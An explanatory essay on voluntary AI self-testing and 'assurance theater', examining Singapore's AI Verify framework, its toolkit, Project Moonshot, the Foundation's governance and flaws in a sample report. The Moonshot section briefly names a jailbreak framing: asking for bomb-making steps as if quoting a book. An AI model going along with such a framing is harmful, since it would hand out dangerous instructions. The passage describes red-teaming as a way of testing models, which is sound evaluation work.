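# Voluntary AI self-testing and the risk of assurance theater: the case of Singapore's AI Verify

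## What counts as assurance about an AI system?

In voluntary AI self-testing, the company that builds or uses an AI system tests it, writes up the results and decides who may read them. Some governments and industry bodies supply toolkits for this, including AI Verify, which Singapore launched in May 2022. Suppose a hospital is choosing software that sorts patients by urgency, and the seller provides its own test report, with accuracy figures and a list of its safety practices. The hospital did not choose the tests or see them run. What has it learned about the software?

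A buyer who receives a seller's test report learns, at least, that the seller will put certain statements in writing. The buyer learns more only if the report would have looked different had the software been bad.

The hospital wants assurance, meaning evidence that gives someone outside a company good reason to rely on a claim about its system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks and impacts, for instance against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the findings. The goal is "justified trust", which requires both a system that deserves trust and communication that lets people see that it does.

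People in the field disagree about whether a seller can supply assurance about its own product. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from the AI policy organization Fathom, makes independence part of the definition of assurance, which rules out a seller's own work. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) expect outsiders to be more impartial, but they also offer their assessment materials to companies examining their own systems. Under the definition above, a seller's report counts as assurance if it gives an outsider good reason to rely on the claim.

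### From a measurement to a promise

Older industries have a settled vocabulary for assurance, defined in ISO/IEC 17000, a standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), restates its main terms as plain questions: how should the product perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and will it still perform that way next week?

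Testing answers only the question of how we know. The current edition of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. If the hospital's software ranked 94 patients in 100 correctly, that would be a test result, not yet a statement that the software is good enough. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) stress in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, that a test can support such a statement but does not include one. To make the statement, somebody has to name a requirement (say, 90 in 100), decide whether the evidence shows that the product meets it, and sign. ISO/IEC call the signed statement an attestation.

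An audit is broader than a test. The auditor gathers information, which may include test results, records and interviews, and evaluates it objectively against requirements set beforehand. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) add in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that readers can act on an external audit only if it has a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. A risk assessment, by contrast, can end with an open-ended list of concerns.

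Certification is an attestation about a product, process or similar object by a body independent of both its maker and its user. Accreditation is an attestation that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. An accredited laboratory can test a poor product and report that it is poor without endangering its accreditation, so a seller's claim that a product was "tested by an accredited laboratory" describes the laboratory and doesn't show that the product did well.

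Even a signed statement covers only what the requirement behind it covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, a buyer who cares about electrical safety can't tell from a perfect result whether the pot is safe. A statement can also go out of date, and this happens sooner for AI than for coffee pots because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

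AI companies and researchers use these words more loosely than the standards bodies do. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of 58 documents on AI audits, reports from earlier surveys that the meaning of "audit" has become ambiguous and that practices called audits often lack independent oversight. Kim and colleagues use "audit" for a backward-looking check on outcomes, usually after deployment, and "assurance" for constructive work on both processes and outcomes throughout a system's life. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work with deep access to a developer's non-public information. A buyer who reads that a system "has undergone an audit" therefore cannot tell from the word which of these took place.

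### The seller, the buyer and everyone else

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's interest in the product. A first party is the organization that provides the product, and the category includes designers, owners, investors and advertisers. A second party has an interest in using the product, and the category includes purchasers, consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer protection laws. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

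ISO/IEC class an assessment as first-party even when an outside consultant carries it out, if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. Control matters more here than payment. Lam and colleagues point out that financial auditors normally take fees from the firms they audit, under rules meant to contain the conflict of interest, though how independent the auditors remain is a matter of degree. The AI literature can be less strict about who counts as a third party. Kim and colleagues describe one as someone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include the same company's audit department.

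A supplier's declaration of conformity is a seller's formal statement that its own product meets a given requirement. ISO/IEC (2004) set general requirements for such declarations in one standard and cover the supporting documents in a companion part. The supplier may rely on an outside laboratory's tests, but the declaration is first-party because the supplier signs it. Many people would call this self-certification, but Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, deprecates that term because readers could confuse the supplier's signature with a certifier's.

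According to Carnahan and Phelps, regulators and buyers generally accept a supplier's declaration when a faulty product would do little harm, when the law provides suitable penalties for selling it, or when someone can take it off the market. US agencies ask for more where those conditions look too weak. Children's products need independent third-party testing, on top of penalties and a recall system. Radio transmitters need a certificate from a private body approved by the communications regulator, and that body must keep sampling products after issuing the certificate.

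A voluntary AI test report can provide less assurance than a supplier's declaration. If the seller lists figures and practices without stating that the system meets any requirement, the seller has made fewer claims that could turn out to be false. This matters because consumer protection law often provides clear remedies against false claims, as NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), a US government analysis, notes. Invented figures would still count as a false claim, but a flattering selection of true figures is harder to challenge.

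### Who tests, who checks and who gets to read

What a buyer learns about an AI system depends on whether the company runs its own tests, whether someone else checks the work, and whether the company has to publish the result. Existing arrangements show that these choices are independent of one another.

Lam and colleagues favor what they call indirect verification, in which the company tests its own system and submits the evidence to an outside auditor. The auditor judges the quality of the testing against public criteria and discloses at least part of the result. They prefer this approach partly because it is efficient and partly because an auditor who ran the tests would be judging their own work. They concede that direct testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping.

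Conversely, some outside assessments are never made public. Lam and colleagues report that most AI auditing efforts publish neither outcomes nor procedures, often because of a confidentiality agreement with the client. Brundage and colleagues find that developers of the most capable models can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.

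A law could also require a company to publish its own test results without requiring anyone to check them. Readers might still learn little from the results because, as Brundage and colleagues explain, public information rarely includes enough detail to show under what conditions an evaluation took place, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

Voluntary schemes like AI Verify let the company decide whether to test alone or hire help, whether to invite an outside check, and whether to publish the report.

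### Theater and washing

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, coined the term "security theater" in 2003, according to the magazine profile *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007). In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) applied it to measures that make people feel safer without making them any safer. One example is the office lobby guard who looks at photo IDs. Schneier wrote that nobody has ever explained how a visitor having a photo ID protects the building.

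By analogy, assurance theater is testing that looks like scrutiny but produces no evidence that could have counted against the product. The analogy is inexact because the guard in the lobby fails to stop intruders, whereas a theatrical test fails to inform anybody, even when the product is excellent. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a post from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, similarly describes current fairness audits as "legitimation theater".

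In another essay, *In Praise of Security Theater*, Schneier allowed that security theater can do good when people are more frightened than the facts warrant, because it brings their sense of the risk closer to the real risk. This defense does not apply well to product testing, because an empty test could lead a nervous hospital to buy bad software just as easily as good software.

Audit washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a doubtful product or practice look acceptable. The term describes how people use an audit, while "theater" describes the testing itself. A careful, honest test of the coffee pot's cord is not theater, but if the heating element is doubtful and the maker cites the cord test as proof that the pot is safe, the maker is audit washing. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) use a related term, "safety-washing", in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*,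 and say that internal auditing easily turns into it.

Critics of voluntary self-testing argue that a company that chooses its own tests, grades them and decides who sees the results will nearly always look good. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of this in other industries.

Defenders of self-testing can reply that it has purposes besides persuading outsiders, since NTIA lists better internal processes as a use of evaluation in its own right. A company that tests early can fix faults while repairs are cheap. This is one reason Kim and colleagues want assurance to be proactive, aimed at improvement and possibly voluntary.

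### What a good report is worth

A good report is informative only if an unsound system would probably have failed to get one. That is the yardstick for any scheme, voluntary or compulsory, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how it works:

P(sound | good report) = P(good report | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(good report | sound) × P(sound) + P(good report | unsound) × P(unsound)]

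A system is sound here if it does what the buyer needs. Suppose 500 of 1,000 systems are sound, and all 500 get good reports. If 80% of the unsound systems also get good reports, 500 of the 900 good reports belong to sound systems, so a good report should raise a buyer's confidence that a system is sound from 50% to about 56%. If only 20% of the unsound systems get good reports, 500 of the 600 good reports belong to sound systems, and the buyer's confidence should rise to about 83%. If all the unsound systems get good reports, confidence should stay at 50%, however long the report is. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured these rates for AI test reports.

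Under the formula, a report's value depends on how much more likely sound systems are to pass than unsound ones, not on how hard the test is to pass. A harsh test that only half of sound systems and 10% of unsound ones pass also raises the buyer's confidence from 50% to about 83%. Adding weak reports doesn't help much. The buyer would need eight reports from tests that 80% of unsound systems pass to outdo one from a test that 20% pass, and each of the eight would need a separate chance of catching an unsound system. Running the same test eight times would not be enough, because a test that misses a fault once will probably miss it again.

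Critics and defenders of self-testing are also talking about different numbers in Bayes' rule. Critics are concerned with how many unsound systems get good reports, while defenders are concerned with how many systems are sound in the first place. Suppose self-testing prompts so many repairs that 700 of the 1,000 systems are now sound, while 80% of the rest still get good reports. A buyer who sees a good report should be about 74% confident that the system is sound. But a buyer who knew of the repairs would have been 70% confident without reading the report, so it would do very little to help buyers tell sound systems from unsound ones, even though self-testing had greatly improved the products.

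First-party evidence can still have value, and third-party evidence is not automatically reliable. A supplier who faces a heavy fine for a false declaration has reason not to sign one for an unsound product, which lowers the share of good reports that are undeserved. That share may rise when an outside tester's client sets the scope and can withhold the result.

The report does not include the share. To estimate it, the hospital would need to know which tests the scheme requires, what the pass mark is, if there is one, and how often companies get bad results. If no company ever has, either every system tested was sound or the scheme gives unsound ones good results, and the hospital cannot tell which from a single good report.

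## What is AI Verify, and who runs it?

AI Verify consists of a testing framework, which is a checklist of practices for companies that build or use AI, and a toolkit, which is free software that tests a model and records the company's answers to the checklist. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore government agency responsible for developing the country's digital economy, created the framework and toolkit with the Personal Data Protection Commission, the privacy regulator. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, has maintained them since 2023, and several large AI companies have voting seats on the committee that guides the foundation's work.

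### From written advice to software

AI Verify grew out of the Model AI Governance Framework, a set of voluntary recommendations that Singapore published in 2019. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, says the government asked private companies to keep automated decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and advised them on practical questions such as how closely a person should supervise a given decision. In 2020 the government published a second edition, along with a self-assessment checklist that companies could use to compare their practices with the advice. AI Verify followed two years later and added a way to measure the model as well as the company's procedures.

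The Future of Privacy Forum links this step to events in Europe. In February 2020 the European Commission set out plans for an AI law, and it soon became clear that the law might apply to companies based elsewhere. Singapore's government did not want strict rules of its own because they might discourage investment, and it knew that a small country usually has to adapt to international rules. A testing scheme built on principles that many governments already shared could help companies sell in several markets. IMDA also hoped to learn what good performance looked like from companies' results, and to attract a local industry of AI testers.

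IMDA and the commission launched AI Verify as a pilot in May 2022, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ten companies had already tried it or commented on it, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's launch statement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). They included Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and the Singaporean bank DBS. The pilot listed 11 principles but had no way yet to assess three of them, including security.

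In June 2023 IMDA released the framework and the toolkit's code online for anyone to use or change, and set up the Foundation. IMDA announced that more than 50 companies had by then shown interest in the pilot, but did not report how many of them had finished a test. Microsoft, a member of the Foundation, republished the announcement as *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023).

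In April 2025, the Foundation added Veritas to the scheme, which covers the Singapore central bank's testing requirements for financial firms. On 29 May 2025, it extended the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In October 2026, IMDA also published a starter kit for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

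AI Verify has remained voluntary. IMDA wrote in 2023 that Singapore did not then intend to regulate AI in general, but that work on testing tools and standards would help make later regulation effective. On that view, the scheme is partly a way for the government to find out which tests work before making any of them mandatory.

### One check, from principle to evidence

The framework has four levels: principles, outcomes, processes and evidence. A principle is a broad aim, such as transparency or fairness. For each principle, the framework sets out the outcomes a company should achieve, the processes that should lead to each outcome, and the evidence that the company has followed those processes.

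The first check in IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025) shows how this works. The principle is transparency, meaning that people affected by an AI system should get the information they need to understand its results. The outcome is that the company tells them about matters such as the system's purpose, limits and risks, at suitable times and in an accessible form. The process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is a document containing that policy. The company then ticks "yes", "no" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *8. Complete Process Checklist*, part of the toolkit's manual, "yes" means that the company has implemented the item and has documents showing this.

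The check requires less than the principle, because its evidence is what the company has on file rather than what patients or customers understand. A firm selling triage software to a hospital could truthfully tick "yes" on the day it finished writing the policy, even if no patient ever heard from the firm. Later transparency checks also rely on documents, but they come closer to the aim, for example by calling for evidence that the company has told people it uses AI or has reported the system's accuracy and limitations.

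A tick of this kind is weak evidence about the product, because a company can write a communication policy about as easily for a bad system as for a good one. But the tick is easier to verify than a vague promise to be transparent, since an outsider with access to the company's files could find out in minutes whether the policy exists.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the web page that introduces the scheme, currently gives a total of 106 checks across the 11 principles. The table shows the number of checks for each principle and whether the 2025 framework includes a technical test for it, meaning a measurement that software makes on the model itself. In the table, "traditional" AI means models that sort cases into categories or predict a number.

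| Principle | Checks | Technical test for traditional AI | Technical test for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | No | No |
| Explainability | 1 | Yes | No |
| Reproducibility | 10 | No | No |
| Safety | 17 | No | Yes |
| Security | 14 | No | No |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Data governance | 4 | No | No |
| Accountability | 14 | No | No |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | No | No |
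| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 | No | No |

The number of checks depends on the edition. The PDF of the 2025 framework contains 112, of which 104 apply to generative AI. The website's figures for most principles match the generative AI list. The toolkit for traditional models has 85 checks. In every edition, the great majority are process checks, which cover practices and paperwork. IMDA and the Foundation label only five of the 112 items as technical testing, and only three of those five apply to any one kind of system. Seven of the 11 principles have no technical test.

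Some principles have to be checked through documents, because no software can measure, for example, whether a company has made somebody responsible for its AI system. Relying on documents is harder to justify for security, since a tester can attack a system and see what happens. The framework's security checks also rely on documents, although one specifically calls for records of testing before release. A process check can therefore rest on a real test that the company ran with other tools, or on little more than a training course and an attendance sheet.

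The Foundation has also matched its checklist to other frameworks, including the US government's guidance on managing AI risks and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. This helps companies reuse their paperwork, but it does not certify them under ISO/IEC 42001.

### What the toolkit measures

The hospital's triage software would count as traditional AI because it takes facts about a patient and assigns a level of urgency. To test it, the seller loads the model into the toolkit as a file, along with a set of cases whose right answers are known. The toolkit then does black-box testing, which means it runs the cases through the model and examines the inputs and outputs but not the model's internal workings. The tests run on the seller's own computers, so the seller does not have to show its model or patient data to anyone.

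To test robustness, the toolkit measures the model's accuracy, adds noise to the data and measures again. If the model ranks 94 patients in 100 correctly on clean data and 80 on noisy data, the seller learns that small errors in a nurse's notes could matter a good deal. To test fairness, the toolkit compares error rates between groups, such as men and women. The company picks the groups and the measure. For explainability, the toolkit estimates how much each input, such as age or pulse, contributed to the model's output. A doctor would still have to judge whether those contributions made medical sense.

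The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the toolkit takes these measurements with existing, widely used open-source programs, such as SHAP for explainability and Fairlearn for fairness. A capable data science team could have run them without AI Verify. The toolkit puts them in one place, next to the checklist, and turns the results into a report. The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* says that the user lays out the report first, and that the layout determines which tests and checks the company has to complete. Ready-made templates cover the standard set.

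The toolkit handles common kinds of models that learn from labeled examples, mostly with data in tables or images, but it has no test for chatbots. The AI Verify Foundation stated in a two-page primer from 2023, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, that the toolkit could not test generative AI or large language models, the systems behind chatbots. AI Verify had appeared six months before ChatGPT, and within a year the world's best-known AI products were ones it could not test.

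### Project Moonshot

In response, the Foundation launched a separate tool, Project Moonshot, in May 2024. Moonshot has two ways of testing language models and applications built on them.

Moonshot supports two kinds of testing, benchmarking and red teaming. Benchmarking resembles an exam. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a local example: the tester asks the model whether it is true that nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, is an Indian dish that comes with braised chicken. The dish is Malay. Moonshot puts many such questions to the model and computes a score. In red teaming, a person or a program tries to provoke bad behavior. In an example from a primer by the AI Verify Foundation (2024), the tester asks for the steps to make a bomb and pretends that they come from a book. Moonshot's core benchmarks cover false statements, bias in decisions, undesirable content,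 data leaks and vulnerability to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The toolkit for traditional models needs the model as a file, which a seller will rarely hand over. Moonshot, by contrast, can test a model running elsewhere by sending it questions over the internet. The AI Verify Foundation says that for models from well-known suppliers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the tester only has to supply an access key. A hospital considering a chatbot could therefore run Moonshot itself, but it would probably need the seller's cooperation to test the triage model.

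Moonshot also has limits. A benchmark shows only how a model does on the questions in it, and a red team that finds no fault may not have looked in the right place. Users can add their own questions to make the test more relevant to a maternity ward, for example, but a buyer can't compare the scores of two companies that added different questions. Moonshot also has no counterpart to the toolkit's explainability test. IMDA and the Foundation acknowledge in the 2025 framework that it may be impossible to explain how some models arrived at a particular output. Moonshot does follow Singapore's guidelines in reporting a margin of error and encouraging testers to study individual failures, which helps a careful reader more than a single score would.

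A company with a generative product now uses Moonshot for the measurements and separate software to run the process checks and produce a summary report. Anyone who hears that a product "used AI Verify" would need to ask which of these tools the company ran.

### "Objective and verifiable", with no pass or fail

In their 2022 launch statement, the Ministry of Communications and Information and its partners presented AI Verify as a way to demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner". They added in the same statement that AI Verify does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a system tested under it is completely safe or free from risks or biases. IMDA repeated both points in 2023. In its primer that year, the Foundation explained that not defining ethical standards means there is "no pass or fail".

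AI Verify's lack of a pass mark matters more than its lack of a guarantee, because no test can guarantee that a product is completely safe. AI Verify provides tests but sets no requirements for the results, so they do not establish that a product is good enough. If the triage model makes twice as many errors with elderly patients as with young ones, the toolkit can show the difference, but the scheme sets no limit on how large it may be.

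According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the framework had room for thresholds from the start, but IMDA left them out of the pilot because the technology, its uses and the testing methods were changing so quickly. IMDA planned to add them as it gained experience. This reasoning is fair, since an error rate that is harmless in a program recommending films could be intolerable in a hospital, and a single threshold for both would be arbitrary.

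Three years later, the 2025 framework still left the decision to the company. For generative AI, it tells the company to identify people, such as the product manager or the risk team, to decide whether the scores are acceptable. For fairness in traditional models, the system's owner chooses the measure. The owner also sets the accepted limits when the company checks that a model gives consistent answers. A conscientious company may set strict limits, but nothing stops a careless one from choosing limits that its product already meets.

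"Objective" reasonably describes part of this. Two people who run the same robustness test on the same model and data should get much the same number, whatever they think of the product. The word applies less well to choosing the data, measure and acceptable score, or to judging that a policy document is adequate.

AI Verify makes a company's self-testing easier to verify, because the tests are public and standardized and each process check names the document to ask for. But it does not require anyone outside the company to verify the results. Even where the 2025 framework calls for "independent oversight" of a system, the reviewers only have to be different people from those who train and deploy the model, and they can all work for the same employer.

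An outside auditor could use the tools just as well. The Foundation lists external auditors among the framework's intended users, and its FAQ describes the toolkit as an audit and testing tool for independent third parties as well as for self-assessment. The 2022 statement emphasized self-testing, so the Foundation has since broadened how it presents the toolkit. An auditor who ran the toolkit on the triage model, using patient data the seller had never seen, would produce much stronger evidence than the seller could with the same software. When AI Verify results are weak evidence, it is mostly because of who ran the tests and under what rules.

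At the end of the 2025 framework, IMDA also disclaims liability for any loss resulting from reliance on the document. Such clauses are routine in government guidance, but a hospital that bought bad software after reading a favorable report should not expect compensation from IMDA. Any claim it had would be against the seller.

### Who owns the Foundation, and who votes

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company and a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, according to its *About the Foundation*. Companies can join as general or premier members. The founding premier members in 2023 were IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company set up by Singapore's state investor Temasek. Aicadium is no longer listed, and AWS, Dell and Resaro, a firm that tests AI systems, have joined, bringing the total to nine, including IMDA.

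IMDA says it brought in industry because it lacks the expertise to develop AI testing by itself. It wrote that methods of testing AI were still immature in 2023 and that there was a need to "crowd in the best expertise" from companies and researchers. The Foundation likewise says, "We cannot develop AI testing alone." This is plausible, because the people who know most about how language models fail often work for the companies that build them, and a toolkit designed without them might measure the wrong things. Industry also has a large part in writing technical standards in most other fields.

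The companies have their own reasons to take part. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, Aicadium described its commitment to developing technical audits and third-party test laboratories, a business that would grow if more companies tested their AI. A supplier of language models, by contrast, would benefit if Moonshot's benchmarks left out tests that its models do badly on.

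The AI Verify Foundation's membership charter gives each premier member one representative, with one vote, on the Governing Committee. Two-thirds of the representatives make a quorum, and a simple majority decides, so with nine premier members, six have to attend and four can carry a motion. IMDA has one vote, while IBM and Red Hat, which IBM has owned since 2019, have one each. Changing the charter takes two-thirds of all the representatives, so on paper six companies could rewrite it against IMDA's wishes.

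The committee's powers are narrower than its voting rules suggest. The charter has it offer "guidance" on the Foundation's strategy and membership, but gives it the stronger role of "setting the direction" for the product roadmap, the plan for what the tools will do next. The list of its responsibilities does not mention the budget, the staff or the choice of directors. According to a footnote, premier members are not members of the Foundation under company law and have none of the rights of such members. IMDA, as the owner, keeps those rights. If the companies and IMDA fell out, IMDA would control the organization, though it might lose the expertise it set up the Foundation to get.

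The charter doesn't specify what membership costs, and it leaves each member's rights and obligations to a separate agreement. The charter alone therefore doesn't show whether premier members pay for their seats or how much the Foundation depends on their money.

IMDA also works with some of these companies outside the Foundation. In June 2026 it announced an AI safety partnership with Microsoft (CNA, *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership*, 2026). Microsoft helped shape AI Verify before its 2022 launch, sits on the committee that steers it, and sells AI products that other companies may test with the Foundation's tools. This is a conflict of interest, and outsiders would want to see how the Foundation handles it, though none of this shows that Microsoft or any other member has skewed a test in its own favor.

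The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise, although it may hold open meetings. The code and the framework are public, and anyone may propose changes to the code. An outside researcher can read every test the Foundation has released and point out its weaknesses, but can't find out whether the committee ever considered a tougher test and rejected it.

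## What does an AI Verify report tell its reader?

A company that runs AI Verify on a traditional model gets a report it can show to customers. The clearest public example is the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), a 71-page sample about a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The company, the data and the answers are all placeholders. The company is called "ABC Company Pte Ltd", the data files have "mock" in their names, and within nearly every principle the checklist answers rotate through yes, no and not applicable. The sample therefore shows what information an outsider can get from the format, but it is not evidence of how any company behaves.

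The first four pages introduce the scheme and summarize the results. Another 15 go through the 11 principles, with advice for the company. The full checklist fills the next 44 pages, and the last eight give details of the technical tests.

The AI Verify Foundation still offered a "dummy report" for download in July 2026, but its current pages on the framework and the toolkit have no sample from a later edition. The format has probably changed little for models of this kind. *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the Foundation's guide to the toolkit's second version, still has 85 checks and technical tests in the same three areas.

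The wording of the checks has changed more. One check in the 2023 sample covers whether a model gives the same output for the same input, with a statistical limit on how much repeated results may differ. In the 2025 edition, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, the system's owner sets the limit. That suits chatbots, which often word the same answer differently each time, but it removes a numerical standard that companies had not set for themselves. The 2025 edition adds a suggestion that companies share their AI Verify reports with users and authorities, but a company can satisfy that check with other documents, such as a model card (a short description of a model and its limits).

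### Eighty-five answers and no documents

Of the 85 process checks in the sample, 32 have the answer "yes", 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable". The reader doesn't see the documents supporting a "yes". For each check, the AI Verify Foundation names only the type of document, often just "internal documentation".

One of the fairness checks covers counterfactual fairness, which means that a model's decision about a person stays the same if you change only an attribute such as gender. The sample answer is "yes", so the company has documented an assessment of this. The reader does not learn what the assessment found, and a lender whose model had failed it badly could truthfully give the same answer.

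Companies could fix much of this in the comments. The AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist* invites them to describe how they carried out a practice or recorded the evidence, and to explain a "no" or "not applicable". If a lender wrote that it had switched the gender of 2,000 test applicants and that 12 decisions changed, a reader would learn a lot. But a company can also write very little. For two of the principles in the sample, the toolkit printed "The company did not provide any reason" where a summary comment should be.

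The toolkit also generates written statements from a company's answers. The principle on society and the environment has a single check in this edition, and the sample answer is "yes". Based on that answer, the toolkit prints on the principle's page that the "Company has considered the broader implications of the AI system". No assessor was involved, and any company that ticked the same box would get the same sentence, but a reader could easily take it for an assessor's finding.

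The totals don't work as a score either, because some checks overlap. The AI Verify Foundation acknowledges the overlap in its FAQ and says it can reinforce important ideas. In the sample, a check on data quality appears under reproducibility and again under data governance, in practically the same words. The answer is "no" the first time and "yes" the second. At least three other pairs of checks require the same or nearly the same evidence but have different answers. Rotating placeholders were bound to produce such contradictions, but nothing in the report points them out. A real company could contradict itself by accident, or because two departments filled in different parts, and a customer would have to read the annex closely to notice. A customer who did so could also use the repeated questions to test how carefully the company had answered.

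The report's format makes it somewhat harder for a company to avoid an awkward check by answering "not applicable". The summary page counts "no" and "not applicable" separately, but the pages for each principle list both under the heading "Company did not implement the following testable criteria fully". For reproducibility, the sample lists ten criteria there, five for each answer. This grouping is unfair to a company with a good reason for its answer, such as one that built its own model and so had no outside supplier's accuracy claims to verify. The reader has to go to the comments to tell good reasons from bad ones. One of the sample's "not applicable" answers is for independent oversight of the system's development, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a lender to call that irrelevant.

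### Three tests "successfully run"

The summary page shows "3 / 3" under "tests successfully run". The lines below give the number of tests that failed to complete and the number that the user skipped, so "successfully" means only that the software finished. The mock model did badly, but a seller could still truthfully write "all three AI Verify tests successfully run" in a brochure for it.

The poor results are in the robustness test, where the model was correct for 50% of the applicants in the original data and 26% in the altered data. The chart has a warning beneath it that the model may not be robust, along with suggested remedies such as adding noise to the training data. The report doesn't comment on the 50%, which a lender could match by tossing a coin. The sample has no separate test of accuracy on ordinary data, and the figure appears only as a baseline for the robustness test, on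 page 12. A hospital buying triage software would probably want that number before any other.

The toolkit altered the data using a method called a boundary attack. The software adds enough noise to a case to make the model get it wrong, then removes the noise little by little while keeping the answer wrong. The result should be a case only just different enough from the original to cause an error. Researchers developed the method for images, where small changes to the pixels still leave a recognizable picture. It is less suited to loan applications, because most numbers make no sense in most of their columns. In the sample's worked example, an 86-year-old applicant with an income of 64,570 becomes an applicant aged 0 with an income of about 154,521. The applicant's gender code changes from 1 to 233,601, and their race code from 2 to 37,768.

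No lender will receive that application, and any well-designed online form would reject it. The 26% is therefore a poor measure of how well the model would handle typing errors or unusual customers. In the annex, the AI Verify Foundation warns that the method is "not well-tested" on tabular data and that readers should interpret the results with caution. The warning comes 57 pages after the result. The toolkit's second version still uses the boundary attack on tabular data.

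Nonsensical inputs probably make a model look worse than realistic ones would, which gives a seller with a bad score a credible reason to dismiss it. A buyer would learn more from a milder test with realistic errors, such as a misplaced decimal point in the applicant's income.

The annex also contradicts the main text. It repeats the two accuracy figures, 50% and 26%, but follows them with "The performance for both datasets are the same." This looks like a stock sentence that the software inserted by mistake. A few lines earlier, the annex gives a "successful perturbed rate" of 100% without defining it. The rate can't mean that the attack reversed every prediction, because in a yes-or-no model that would swap the right and wrong answers and leave accuracy at 50%. Errors like these matter more in generated text than in a report written by a person, because the same template could repeat them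 for every company until someone corrected it.

### Gender compared, race left out

The explainability test ranks the model's inputs by how much they contributed to its predictions. The loan amount comes first, followed by income, age, gender and race. A line of text states that the eight inputs in the chart account for 100% of the predictions. No other result was possible, because the model has only eight inputs.

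The ranking is still one of the most useful things in the sample, because it shows that the model uses gender and race. One of the fairness checks refers to sensitive features that companies should keep out of a model's training and use only to evaluate its fairness, and another gives gender and race as examples of sensitive features. A reader who put these pages together could ask the lender why its model uses them, but the toolkit does not make the connection itself. It also advises companies that don't want to reveal their inputs to consider grouping them into more generic categories before sharing the results. If the lender grouped gender and race under "personal details", the ranking would no longer show that the model uses them.

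For the fairness test, the user selected gender as the feature to compare. The sample report therefore contains some evidence about whether the model treats men and women alike, but none about race, although race ranks just below gender among the inputs. The software could have compared racial groups too, and the annex uses race as its example when explaining how the toolkit handles features with more than two groups.

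The main fairness page shows two measures that the user chose. One is false discovery rate parity, which depends on how often the model is wrong when it gives a particular answer:

False discovery rate = wrong positive predictions ÷ all positive predictions

False discovery rate parity = the difference between the two groups' rates

The toolkit does the calculation twice, once with each of the model's two answers as the "positive" one, and reports a gap of 0.04 for Class 0 and 0.01 for Class 1. The sample doesn't define the classes, but suppose Class 0 means "will repay" and Class 1 means "will default". A gap of 0.04 could then mean that 14 in 100 of the men the model expected to repay went on to default, against 10 in 100 of the women. A gap of 0.01 could mean that 21 in 100 of the men the model expected to default would have repaid, against 20 in 100 of the women. People wrongly marked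 as future defaulters miss out on loans they should have had.

The company decides whether a gap of 0.04 is too large. According to the report's stock text, the ideal is close to zero, but "there is no recommendation for further action" if the company considers the gap negligible and acceptable. An outsider would struggle to judge this independently because the report doesn't show which gender is code 0 and which is code 1, how many people were in each group, or how much of the gap could be due to chance. If the figures of 14% and 10% came from 300 men and 300 women, the margin of error on the gap would be about five percentage points either way, and there might be no real difference. With ten times as many people, the margin would be under two points, and the gap would probably be real.

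The fairness figures also fail a simple arithmetic check. In any group, the shares of positive predictions that are wrong and right add up to 100%, so the gap between two groups must be the same size for both measures. If 14% are wrong for men and 10% for women, then 86% and 90% are right, and both gaps are four points. But for Class 0, the annex gives a gap of 0.04 for the wrong predictions and 0.026 for the right ones, a difference too large to come from rounding. Either the software uses a different formula from the one in the annex, or one of the figures is wrong. The annex also swaps the definitions of the false negative rate and the false positive rate.

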